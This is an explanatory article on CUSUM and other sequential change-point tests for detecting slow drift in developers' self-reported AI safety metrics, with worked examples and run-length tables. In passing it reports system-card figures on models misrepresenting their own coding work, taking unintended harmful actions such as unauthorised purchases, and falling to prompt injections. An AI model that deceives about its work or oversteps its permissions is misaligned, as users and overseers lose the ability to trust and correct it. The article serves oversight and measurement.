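# CUSUM and other sequential tests for slow drift in self-reported AI safety metrics

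## Safety metrics, sampling noise and what a single report can show

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is the best-known sequential change-point test. It is used to detect small, lasting changes in a series of measurements. The analyst adds up how far the measurements have deviated from their usual level, rather than judging each one on its own, and raises an alarm when the total grows too large.

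A safety metric is a number that summarises an AI model's behaviour on a safety test, such as the share of harmful requests it complies with. Developers mostly run these tests on their own models and publish the results themselves, so the figures are self-reports. Each figure carries some random error because a test uses a limited number of prompts. A metric can therefore worsen a little with every release while no single release looks worse than chance would allow. Whether a sequential test can detect such a decline depends first on what developers publish, how often they publish it, and how noisy the numbers are.

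### What developers publish, and how often

Most of the figures appear in system cards, documents that developers release alongside a new model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, came out on 1 September. In one test, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted how often the response gave no help with the harm. The corresponding failure rate was 5.33% through the API, which programmers use to reach the model directly, and 0.47% on the consumer site Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions to every conversation.

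An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an adversary gets a model to do something it should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan using 1,810 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 tries per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also measured deception, meaning how often a model misrepresents its own work. On coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as Astra. In simulated office work, Astra produced an unintended harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4% of tasks, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

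Both companies publish often enough to produce a series. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026, its Sonnet 5 card 30 June and its Opus 5 card 24 July. The September card followed, and another card came with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of the next version, on 9 November. That makes at least five cards in five months. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists eight recent cards and updates, though some cover narrow products such as an image generator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of 7 October, has many of the same test headings as the Astra card, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

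Anthropic also writes risk reports, which follow a separate schedule and cover all its models at once. The August 2026 *Risk Report* makes a chain of claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". These reports help readers interpret a metric but add few points to a time series. Other developers disclose less, and sequential tests can't be run on unpublished metrics. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared eight developers in late 2025 and found no mention of tests for scheming or misalignment at Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

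### Sampling noise

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a model and the model complies with 20 of them. The failure rate is 2%. With another 1,000 prompts of the same kind the count might well be 17 or 24, although the model had not changed. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of this random error. For a failure rate *p* on *n* independent prompts,

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044,

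or about 0.44 percentage points. Because *n* sits under a square root, a developer who wants to halve the error needs four times as many prompts.

Let 2% be the baseline: the metric's level when nothing has changed, against which an analyst compares later reports. Around it lies a noise envelope, the range within which a single report could plausibly fall by chance. Two SEs in each direction cover about 95% of honest reports on an unchanged model, which here means roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. (The formula counts sampling error only; an erratic grader, for one, adds more.)

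Developers do not always publish what a reader needs for this calculation. Anthropic prints a ± margin beside most of its rates, and did so as early as 2025, when it reported a harmless-response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1. But the September table of harmful requests gives neither the number of prompts nor the meaning of the margin, which could be one SE or a 95% interval, about twice as wide. Fable 5.1 has a margin of ±0.73 points at a failure rate of 5.33%, while Opus 5 has ±0.16 points at 3.66%. Either Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on far fewer independent prompts, about a fourteenth as many by the formula above, or it calculated the margins in some other way. Anthropic does give the size of a new test on influence operations, which has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each.

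OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. It gives only percentages for the simulated office tasks, without the number of tasks. That number matters most when the reported rate is zero. Astra took a destructive action in 0.0% of those tasks, and for zero failures the formula gives an SE of zero, which cannot be right. A common rule of thumb instead puts the upper 95% limit at 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks. Zero failures in 100 tasks are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%.

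In the September card, Anthropic also lists earlier models' results beside the new ones, after routine updates to the tests, so the results form a short series. The table below lists the models in order of release, with the published rates converted to failure rates in percent.

| Model (2026) | Harmful requests, API | Harmful requests, Claude.ai | Child safety conversations, API | Self-harm conversations, API |
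|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (9 June) | 3.06 ± 0.21 | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 12 ± 5 | 42 ± 14 |
| Sonnet 5 (30 June) | 3.33 ± 0.15 | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 12 ± 3 | 37 ± 10 |
| Opus 5 (24 July) | 3.66 ± 0.16 | 1.46 ± 0.14 | 14 ± 4 | 31 ± 9 |
| Fable 5.1 (1 September) | 5.33 ± 0.73 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 16 ± 6 | 40 ± 14 |

Harmful compliance through the API rises at every release. The last increase, of 1.67 points, is well outside the margins of error, so a single report was enough to show it. Anthropic pointed out the increase and traced most of it to requests about illegal substances.

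The child safety figures are harder to interpret. They rise from 12% to 16% over four releases, but their margins of error all overlap, and Anthropic could fairly describe the latest as "within the margin of error". Either a real decline in safety or chance could produce these four numbers. The models also belong to different product lines, which makes them harder to compare, and on Claude.ai the child safety failures ended the same period at zero. Selection is another problem, because the self-harm figures show no trend and anyone who searches dozens of columns for a steady rise will find a few by chance.

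### What one report can detect

A metric's true level can worsen through a step shift, where it moves to a new constant value (say from 2% to 2.5% with one release), or through a gradual trend, where it rises a little with each release. Drift means a small, persistent worsening of either kind. The change point is when drift begins, which an outside analyst normally does not know.

The standard tool for judging one report is a fixed-sample test, which the analyst applies once to a set amount of data. For the 2% metric, she chooses a threshold that an unchanged model would exceed in only 5% of reports. Since only worsening matters, she makes the test one-sided and sets the threshold 1.645 SEs above the baseline, at 2.73%. A report on 1,000 prompts therefore raises an alarm if it shows at least 28 failures.

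If the true rate rises to 2.5%, the model complies with a quarter more harmful requests than before, but the rise is only half a point, or about 1.1 SE. Reports then scatter around 2.5%, which is still below the alarm line, so only about a third of them cross it. This probability of detecting a real change is called the power of the test. When the rate has not changed, one honest report in twenty still triggers a false alarm. A stricter line that allows only one false alarm in a hundred would detect the same rise about one time in seven. Large jumps are much easier to detect. At a true rate of 3.5%, nine reports in ten would cross the original line.

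Even these odds are too high, because they assume the baseline is known exactly. Developers usually compare a new model with the previous one, whose figure also has sampling error. The difference between two such reports has an SE of about 0.63 percentage points, which lowers the chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% to roughly one in five.

OpenAI made this kind of judgement about Astra, which did somewhat worse than its predecessor in the hate category of disallowed requests that combine text with images. OpenAI noted that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". That reading may be sound, but if the test's power was about as low as in the example, OpenAI would probably have reached the same verdict whether or not a small regression had occurred.

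Comparing each release with the previous one is also weak because the baseline moves with the drift. Suppose the true failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points at each release. Each comparison of neighbouring reports then has about a 7% chance of raising an alarm, barely more than the 5% chance if the model were not changing. After ten releases, the rate has risen from 2% to 3%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made a related complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about Anthropic's tests for biological risk, which measure dangerous ability rather than failures. Scores had risen modestly and had again stayed below the threshold. "The frog continues to boil," Mowshowitz wrote, and asked Anthropic to clarify what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

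### Judging reports together

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Take eight reports, each on 1,000 fresh prompts and each exactly 1 SE above the 2% baseline. That is 24 or 25 failures per report, and none of the eight reaches the alarm line of 28. Together they contain about 195 failures in 8,000 prompts, where the baseline predicts 160. The expected total grows eightfold over the eight reports, but its random error grows only by √8, to about 12.5 failures. The excess of 35 is therefore about 2.8 times the random error. In general, if *z* is a report's distance above the baseline in SEs, the combined score of *m* equally large reports is

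*z*(combined) = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ) / √*m*, here 8 / √8 ≈ 2.8.

Chance alone produces a score that high about twice in a thousand tries.

Pooling the reports also gives a large gain in power. If the true rate is 2.5% in all eight reports, a pooled test at the 5% level detects the rise about 92% of the time. An analyst who tests each report separately at the 5% level will probably detect it too, but has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Tightening each test to bring that overall risk back to 5% reduces the chance of detecting the rise to about 60%.

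A fixed-sample test can detect a small drift if the analyst knows which reports to pool, but usually she does not. Suppose the first five of the eight reports are exactly at the baseline and the last three are each 1 SE too high. Pooling the last three gives a score of 3/√3, or about 1.7, just above the 1.645 that a one-sided 5% test requires. Pooling all eight gives only 3/√8, or about 1.1, because the five baseline reports dilute the drift. Trying every possible starting point and keeping the highest score raises the false-alarm rate above 5%, because each extra try is another chance for noise to exceed the threshold.

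Anthropic has recently published about one card a month, so an analyst who waits for eight reports before testing may miss a real decline for most of eight months. If she instead repeats the pooled test after every new card, always at the 5% level, she will eventually get a false alarm even if the model never changes. Sequential tests provide an alarm limit that accounts for both the repeated testing and the unknown date when a decline begins.

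## How CUSUM adds up small deviations

A CUSUM chart consists of a single number, *C*, which the analyst updates after every report. She adds the new report's *z*, its distance above the baseline in SEs, to the running total, subtracts a fixed allowance *k*, and writes down zero if the result is negative:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*), starting from *C*₀ = 0.

When *C* reaches a limit *h*, she raises an alarm. Statisticians call *k* the reference value and *h* the decision limit, and measure both in standard errors. A common setting is *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

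Even if the model never changes, a plain sum of *z* values wanders away from zero, typically by 5 SEs after 25 reports and by 10 after 100, so it would eventually cross any fixed limit. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), presents CUSUM as this sum with two changes. Subtracting *k* lowers the sum a little at every report, so only a real worsening can keep it rising for long. The floor at zero prevents good results from offsetting later bad ones. Without it, a model that had done well for a year could get much worse before the sum climbed back to zero.

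### A worked example

This example uses the 2% baseline again, with 1,000 fresh prompts per report, so one SE is about 4.43 failures. In the invented series below, the true failure rate is 2% for the first four reports and 2.5% from the fifth onwards. Values in the table are rounded to two decimals at each step so that readers can check them by hand.

| Report | Failures | *z* | *z* − 0.5 | *C* |
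|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 15 | −1.13 | −1.63 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 26 | 1.36 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 27 | 1.58 | 1.08 | 1.94 |
| 7 | 18 | −0.45 | −0.95 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 27 | 1.58 | 1.08 | 2.07 |
| 9 | 26 | 1.36 | 0.86 | 2.93 |
| 10 | 24 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 3.33 |
| 11 | 27 | 1.58 | 1.08 | 4.41 |
| 12 | 27 | 1.58 | 1.08 | **5.49** |

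No report leaves the noise envelope of 1.1% to 2.9%, and none reaches the 28 failures that would trigger a one-sided 5% test. The chart still raises an alarm at report 12. The seventh report was better than the baseline and halved the total, but it did not erase it. (Real counts would scatter more than these. At a true rate of 2.5%, two or three of the last eight reports would normally reach 28.)

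The chart also gives a rough date and size for the change. Bourazas estimates that the change began just after the last zero, which here means report 5. To estimate the size, the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* divides the final *C* by the number of reports since that zero, then adds *k*. That gives 5.49/8 + 0.5, or about 1.19 SE, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 2.53%.

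The estimated date was exactly right only because the example is tidy. In the chapter's simulated series, the mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth of 15 values. None of the values crosses the usual three-sigma limits, but a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 raises an alarm at the twelfth. The total was last at zero after the first value, so Bourazas's rule would put the change at the second value, six too early. In Bourazas's example, the rule is three samples early. In both cases, chance had already lifted the total a little before the real change.

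### From Shewhart to Page

Sequential detection began in factories with the control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s. An inspector plots each measurement and investigates any point outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations (three sigma) either side of the target. For a safety metric, sigma is the standard error of one report. The inspector thus repeats a fixed-sample test, with a strict threshold, at every point. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the chart's weakness is that it loses information, because each decision ignores all earlier observations.

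Engineers tried to improve the chart by adding rules, such as an alarm after several consecutive points on the same side of the target. These rules catch smaller shifts, but *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that they also make false alarms much more frequent.

A better way of combining observations came from Abraham Wald, who developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. Wald's test decides between two hypotheses and takes only as many observations as it needs. Suppose that one hypothesis is "no change", so that *z* averages 0, and the other is "the metric has worsened by δ", so that *z* averages δ. After each report the analyst calculates how much more probable the result is under the second hypothesis than under the first. If the errors follow a normal curve, the logarithm of that ratio is

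−(*z* − δ)²/2 + *z*²/2 = δ*z* − δ²/2 = δ(*z* − δ/2).

She adds up these logarithms over successive reports. If the sum rises above log((1 − β)/α), she concludes that the metric has worsened, and if it falls below log(β/(1 − α)), she concludes that it has not. Otherwise, she waits for another report. Here α and β are the risks she will accept of a false alarm and of missing a real change, respectively. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the limits are about 4.5 and −2.3. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) works through the algebra in full.

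Dividing every term by δ leaves *z* − δ/2, which is the CUSUM step with *k* = δ/2, so *k* is half the shift that the analyst wants to detect. The normal curves for the changed and the unchanged model cross midway between their centres, so a result below the midpoint favours no change and a result above it favours a change. On average the step is −δ/2 before the change and +δ/2 after it. In the worked example, *k* = 0.5 sets the chart to detect a rise of 1 SE, from 2% to 2.44%. The break-even point is 22.2 failures, so the third report, with 22 failures, added nothing to *C*.

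Wald's test ends when it reaches either conclusion, but someone monitoring a process can't stop at "no change", because the process may change later. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a scheme in *Biometrika* that sets the lower limit at zero and starts a new test whenever the sum reaches it. A CUSUM chart is therefore a series of Wald tests that continues until the sum reaches the upper limit.

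Wang and Xie (2022) derive the same number another way in *Sequential change-point detection*. Suppose an analyst doesn't know when the decline began. She could add up *z* − *k* from every possible starting report to the present. The largest of these sums, or zero if they are all negative, is exactly *C*. CUSUM therefore searches through every possible starting report. This would inflate the false alarms of an ordinary pooled test, but with CUSUM the analyst chooses *h* to allow for the search. The recursion also means she needs to keep only the latest value of *C* instead of computing every sum.

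With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, an alarm means that the reports since the most suspicious starting date are at least *e*⁵, or about 148, times as probable under a 1 SE rise as under no change. This does not mean the odds are 148 to 1 that the model has become worse, because the starting date was chosen to make the ratio as large as possible and the analyst has had many chances to see a large one.

### How long until an alarm

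Page proposed describing a sequential test by its average run length (ARL), the expected number of reports before an alarm, because a single error rate such as 5% does not describe a test that runs indefinitely. The analyst wants a long ARL while nothing has changed (the in-control ARL), since every alarm is then false, and a short ARL once the metric has worsened, since it is then the detection delay.

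Raising *h* lengthens both the in-control ARL and the detection delay, but the ARL grows much faster. The SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), part of a software manual, tabulates run lengths for charts that detect change in one direction. With *k* = 0.5, the in-control ARL is 118 reports at *h* = 3, 335 at *h* = 4, 931 at *h* = 5 and 2,553 at *h* = 6. The delay in detecting a 1 SE shift at the same values of *h* is 6.4, 8.4, 10.4 and 12.4 reports. Each extra unit of *h* therefore makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and adds about two reports to the delay.

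An in-control ARL of 118 is an average, so a chart can give a false alarm much earlier. Knoth (2024), in *Package 'spc'*, the manual for a program that calculates run lengths, reprints figures that Waldmann published in 1986 for *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 3. Half of such charts give a false alarm within 82 reports, and one in twenty does so within the first nine.

For other settings the analyst can use an approximation by David Siegmund, which Bourazas gives as

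ARL ≈ (exp(2*kb*) − 2*kb* − 1) / (2*k*²), where *b* = *h* + 1.166.

The extra 1.166 corrects for the fact that *C* jumps from report to report and usually overshoots *h*. For *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, *b* is 6.166 and the formula gives 938 reports, within 1% of the tabulated 931. To find the delay after a shift of size δ, the analyst replaces *k* with *k* − δ and keeps *h* the same. For δ = 1, the replacement value is −0.5, and the formula gives 10.3 reports against a tabulated 10.4. When δ equals *k*, the formula becomes 0/0, but its limit is *b*², or 38.0, which matches the tabulated value.

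Siegmund's formula is also a useful check on published demonstrations, because a single simulated run is poor evidence of how quickly CUSUM detects a shift and can make it look faster than it is. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with 500 values from an unchanged process followed by values whose mean is 0.1 standard deviations higher. The shift isn't visible in the raw data, but the chart detects it after 60 values. For that design, the formula gives an average delay of nearly 250 values when the CUSUM starts from zero. In Bourazas's example, the true shift is about 0.45 SE and the chart signals on the third sample after the change, while the formula gives an average of about 22 samples. The ten samples after the change happened to average 1.38 SE above target, three times the true shift.

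### The delay compared with a Shewhart chart

The table below compares a CUSUM chart at *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 with a three-sigma Shewhart chart. The CUSUM figures come from *XCHART Statement*, and the other chart's figures come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The one exception is the Shewhart value at 0.25 SE, which is calculated from that chapter's formula. The second column converts each shift to the running example of 1,000 prompts and a 2% baseline.

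| True shift (SE) | True failure rate | Shewhart, both directions | CUSUM, both directions | CUSUM, worsening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 370 | 465 | 931 |
| 0.25 | 2.11% | 281 | 139 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 2.22% | 155 | 38 | 38 |
| 1 | 2.44% | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.89% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Published tables are usually for two-sided charts, which combine one CUSUM for rises and one for falls. Either can give a false alarm, so the in-control ARL is half that of a single CUSUM. An analyst who worries only about worsening can run one CUSUM and get twice the time between false alarms, with almost the same detection delays.

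At a shift of 1 SE, CUSUM needs about a quarter as many reports as the Shewhart chart, although it also gives fewer false alarms. For a shift of 0.25 SE the advantage shrinks to a factor of two. Such a shift is smaller than *k*, so *C* still falls by a quarter of an SE per report on average, and the alarm has to wait for a run of bad luck. A smaller *k* helps here. With *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 8, the delay at 0.25 SE drops from 142 to 84 reports and the delay at 0.5 SE from 38 to 29, while a 1 SE shift takes about one report longer. (The in-control ARL is also somewhat lower, at 737, so part of the gain comes from accepting more false alarms.)

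The Shewhart chart is faster than CUSUM only for large jumps. It detects a 3 SE shift after 2.0 reports on average, compared with 2.6 for CUSUM, and a 4 SE shift after 1.2, compared with 2.0. Bourazas points out that a Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with *k* = 3 and *h* = 0. Since *k* is half the target shift, the three-sigma chart is in effect tuned to a jump of 6 SE. Factories often run both charts together. This would also make sense for safety metrics, which sometimes jump by several SEs in one release, as Anthropic's harmful-request failures did in September, but adding a second chart makes false alarms more frequent.

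### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page devised CUSUM as a practical rule, without a proof that nothing better existed. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, supplied the first strong result. The theorem for CUSUM rests on four assumptions:

- The observations are independent of one another.
- Before the change, they all follow one distribution, which the analyst knows exactly.
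- After the change, they all follow another distribution, which she also knows exactly.
- The change happens at a fixed date, which she does not know.

Lorden then considered every alarm rule whose in-control ARL is at least a chosen number γ, and judged each rule by its worst case, the longest average delay over all possible change dates and observations before the change. For CUSUM, the average delay is longest when those observations leave *C* at zero just as the decline begins.

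Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal. As γ grows without limit, the ratio between CUSUM's worst-case delay and the shortest worst-case delay that any rule can achieve tends to 1. Both delays grow in proportion to log γ / *D*, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that one observation supplies after the change. For a shift of δ in normal data, *D* = δ²/2. Because delay grows with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Raising *h* from 4 to 6 makes the in-control ARL 7.6 times as long, and the theory predicts an extra delay of 2 × log 7.6, or about 4.1 reports, for a 1 SE shift. The tabulated difference is 4.0.

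Lorden's result left open whether another rule might do better at the values of γ that people use. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) showed that, under the same assumptions and worst-case measure, Page's rule is exactly optimal for every γ, not just in the limit. Xie and colleagues note that the proof strictly concerns a slightly modified recursion, which lets the total go below zero for one report before resetting it. With any positive *h*, both versions raise the alarm at the same time.

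By this theorem, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for its target shift among all charts with the same in-control ARL, but not the shortest delay in every case. Textbooks tend to leave out the worst-case condition, as Bourazas does, for instance. Lucas and Crosier showed in 1982 that an analyst can give the chart a head start by starting *C* at *h*/2 instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the delay for a 1 SE shift from 10.4 reports to 6.35 if the shift is there from the first report, and lowers the in-control ARL only from 465 to 430. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a change may also come later, after the head start has worn off. A head start is worth considering when an analyst begins monitoring and suspects that the decline has already begun.

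The four assumptions matter more than the choice of criterion. Wang and Xie warn that CUSUM is no longer optimal when the real distributions differ from the assumed ones, and that the loss depends on how far they differ. Every assumption about the data is doubtful for published safety metrics, because the baseline is itself an estimate, the noise level is often unknown, and successive results may depend on each other. The size of a decline is also unknown in advance. The theorem covers only a shift of exactly the size the analyst designed for, although the table above shows that the chart works tolerably well for somewhat larger or smaller shifts.

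### Two alternatives

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, chart smooths the series instead of summing it. After each report the analyst computes

*E*ₜ = λ*z*ₜ + (1 − λ)*E*ₜ₋₁,

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the average strays too far from zero. With λ = 0.2, the newest report has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. A large λ makes the chart behave like Shewhart's, and a small one gives it a long memory.

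Srivastava and Wu (1993), in *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, found EWMA less efficient than CUSUM when the in-control ARL is large, but the difference is slight in practice. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a CUSUM chart and an EWMA chart that both have an in-control ARL of 465. On average, the EWMA detects a shift of 0.5 SE in 40.4 reports and the CUSUM in 38.0. Both take 10.4 reports for a shift of 1 SE, and for 2 SE the EWMA takes 3.7 and the CUSUM 4.0. An analyst can therefore use an EWMA with very little loss if a smoothed average is easier to explain than a running total with a floor.

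The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is a closer relative of CUSUM. Both use likelihood ratios to calculate how strongly the data favour a change at each possible starting date. CUSUM keeps only the largest ratio, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts adds them all up. Its total is also simple to update, because the analyst only has to add 1 to the previous total and multiply the result by the likelihood ratio of the new report. Pollak and Siegmund found in 1985 that CUSUM detects a change faster when it is present from the start, and Shiryaev–Roberts when it comes after a long quiet period. The second case may better fit a metric that has been stable for years, but few safety metrics have been running that long.

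### Gradual trends

The theorems and most published tables assume a step shift. In *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, Bissell (1984) observed that people often used control charts where the problem was a gradual trend, although the documented run lengths were for steps. Bissell calculated run lengths for a linear trend.

If the metric worsens by 0.1 SE per report and there is no noise, *z* is 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3, and so on. *C* stays at zero for the first five reports because *z* does not exceed *k* = 0.5. From the sixth report, *C* grows by *z* − *k*, which is 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3, and so on. It reaches 4.5 at report 14 and 5.5 at report 15, passing the threshold *h* = 5. By then the metric has worsened by 1.5 SE, from 2% to about 2.66% in the running example.

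Noise changes this result only slightly. Knoth reprints delays from Zou, Liu and Wang's (2009) comparison of one-sided charts, including a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.62 and an EWMA, both with an in-control ARL of about 1,730 reports.

| Worsening per report (SE) | CUSUM delay (reports) | EWMA delay (reports) | Total worsening at the CUSUM alarm (SE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.6 | 92.6 | 0.5 |
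| 0.01 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 21.6 | 21.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

At 0.1 SE per report, the average delay is 14.7 reports, while the noise-free calculation for this slightly higher *h* gives 16. Noise speeds up the alarm because the floor at zero cuts off downward fluctuations and keeps the upward ones. The last column shows that a slower trend takes longer to detect but has moved the metric less by the time of the alarm. A trend ten times slower, at 0.01 SE per report, takes about four times as many reports to trigger the alarm, and by then the metric has moved only 0.6 SE.

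The choice of *k* also matters less for drift than for steps. At a drift of 0.1 SE per report, Zou and colleagues give average detection times of 15.4 reports for *k* = 0.25 and 14.2 for *k* = 0.75, with *h* chosen so that both have the same in-control ARL. At 0.01 SE per report, the difference is larger and the smaller *k* is faster, taking 56.9 reports against 69.3.

A Shewhart chart detects a trend more easily than a small step, because a continuing trend eventually pushes single reports past any limit. It is still slower than charts that accumulate evidence. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991) compared several designs in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, and Knoth reprints some of their results for charts with an in-control ARL of 465. With a drift of 0.1 SE per report, the Shewhart chart took 19.1 reports to signal and three EWMA charts took between 13.1 and 14.6. At 0.01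 SE per report, the gap widened to 96 reports for the Shewhart chart and 54 for the best EWMA. Knoth's own simulation of a Shiryaev–Roberts chart gives 12.6 reports at 0.1 SE, but that chart is one-sided with an in-control ARL of only 500, so its apparent lead over CUSUM comes partly from a looser limit.

In the running example, a rise of 0.1 percentage points per release is about 0.23 SE, so comparisons of neighbouring reports would mostly miss it. Without noise, a CUSUM chart would reach its limit at the ninth report, when the failure rate has risen to 2.9%. This works only if the analyst keeps measuring from the original 2%. If she updates the baseline to match each new release, *z* averages only 0.23, which is less than *k*, and the chart will probably not reach its limit.

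## How many reports, prompts and charts the method needs

The charts so far take one number from each report and assume that its error follows a normal curve. Each number summarizes hundreds or thousands of prompts that the model passed or failed. Applying Wald's likelihood ratio to these individual results gives a Bernoulli CUSUM, named after the mathematical term for a series of independent yes-or-no trials. An analyst can use it to calculate how many prompts it takes to detect a given decline, and from that how many reports and months.

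### Scoring each prompt

Suppose the baseline is 2% and the analyst wants to detect a rise to 2.5%. After each prompt she adds the logarithm of how much more probable the result is at 2.5% than at 2%:

- failure: ln(0.025 / 0.02) = +0.22314
- pass: ln(0.975 / 0.98) = −0.005115

The floor at zero and the alarm limit work as before. In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds derive these scores for any pair of rates. Here one failure raises the total by about as much as 44 passes lower it, so the total tends to rise when more than 2.24% of prompts fail and to fall when fewer do.

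A report with 27 failures in 1,000 prompts adds 27 × 0.22314 − 973 × 0.005115, or about 1.05, to the chart's total. On the invented series of twelve reports in the previous section, the total reaches 5.19 at the twelfth report, so with a limit of 5 this chart raises the alarm at the same report as the chart based on standard errors.

To find the average time to an alarm, the analyst first needs the average score per prompt before and after the change:

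- at 2%: 0.02 × 0.22314 − 0.98 × 0.005115 = −0.000550
- at 2.5%: 0.025 × 0.22314 − 0.975 × 0.005115 = +0.000591

The second number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* for one prompt. A single failure usually carries the total a little past the limit, by about a third of a failure's score on average, so a limit of 5 behaves like *b* = 5.075. Siegmund's approximation, rewritten for these scores, then gives

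in-control ARL ≈ (e^*b* − *b* − 1) / 0.000550 ≈ 280,000 prompts,

detection delay ≈ (*b* + e^−*b* − 1) / 0.000591 ≈ 6,900 prompts.

At 1,000 prompts per report, that is about 280 reports between false alarms and seven reports to detect the rise. Without the overshoot correction, the figures are 260 reports between false alarms and 6,800 prompts to detect the rise. The pooled test described earlier used 8,000 prompts and required the analyst to know when the rise began.

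In *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues calculated exact run lengths for a chart designed to detect a rise from 1% to 2.5%. The in-control ARL was 29,249 items and the average delay was 527, and the approximate formulas above come within 1% of both. A cruder rule, which divides the limit by *D*, overestimates the delay at 609 items because the floor at zero keeps early good results from counting against a change. The rule therefore doesn't always give a minimum for the delay, although Wang and Xie present it that way.

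These delays assume the total is zero when the decline begins. Mousavi and Reynolds consider this assumption too pessimistic for most uses, since a chart that has been running for a while is often above zero. But the difference is small. In the example from Saccucci and colleagues, the average delay falls from 527 items to 488.

An outside analyst usually can't update the chart after every prompt, because she sees only the totals in each report. *A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* (2000) calls a chart that is updated once per batch a binomial CUSUM. It uses the same scores but has fewer chances to cross the limit. With 1,000 prompts per report and a limit of 5, the in-control ARL rises to roughly 900 reports and the delay to nine. If she lowers the limit to just under 4, the ARL returns to about 280 reports and the delay to about seven. Updating once per report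 therefore works nearly as well as updating after every prompt, if she sets the limit for batches.

### From prompts to months

The table below gives approximate delays for several true failure rates. Each row uses a chart designed for that rate, with an in-control ARL of 280,000 prompts. Values in the last three columns are based on 1,000 fresh prompts per report and rounded up to whole reports.

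| True failure rate | Prompts until alarm | Quarterly reports | Monthly reports | Daily reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 57,000 | 14 years | 4.8 years | 57 days |
| 2.25% | 19,000 | 4.8 years | 19 months | 19 days |
| 2.5% | 6,900 | 21 months | 7 months | 7 days |
| 3% | 2,400 | 9 months | 3 months | 3 days |
| 4% | 820 | 3 months | 1 month | 1 day |

If every card repeated the same test, Anthropic's recent pace of about one card a month would be enough to detect a rise to 2.5% within a year. Detecting a rise to 2.1% would take nearly five years, and few current tests are likely to last that long unchanged.

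Medical monitoring has the same limit. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) simulated charts of patients' survival over ten years. The charts tested for changes in the excess hazard, the death rate above that expected in the general population. When the excess hazard changed by 5%, just over half of the charts raised an alarm, even with many patients and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

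Daily measurement shortens the delay but brings false alarms sooner. An in-control ARL of 280 reports is 70 years of quarterly reports, 23 years of monthly ones and only nine months of daily ones. A developer who tests daily and wants a false alarm only every 23 years has to raise the limit from 5 to about 8.4. The delay for a rise to 2.5% then increases from seven days to about 13, which is much shorter than the seven months it takes with monthly tests. An outsider benefits only if the developer publishes the daily results.

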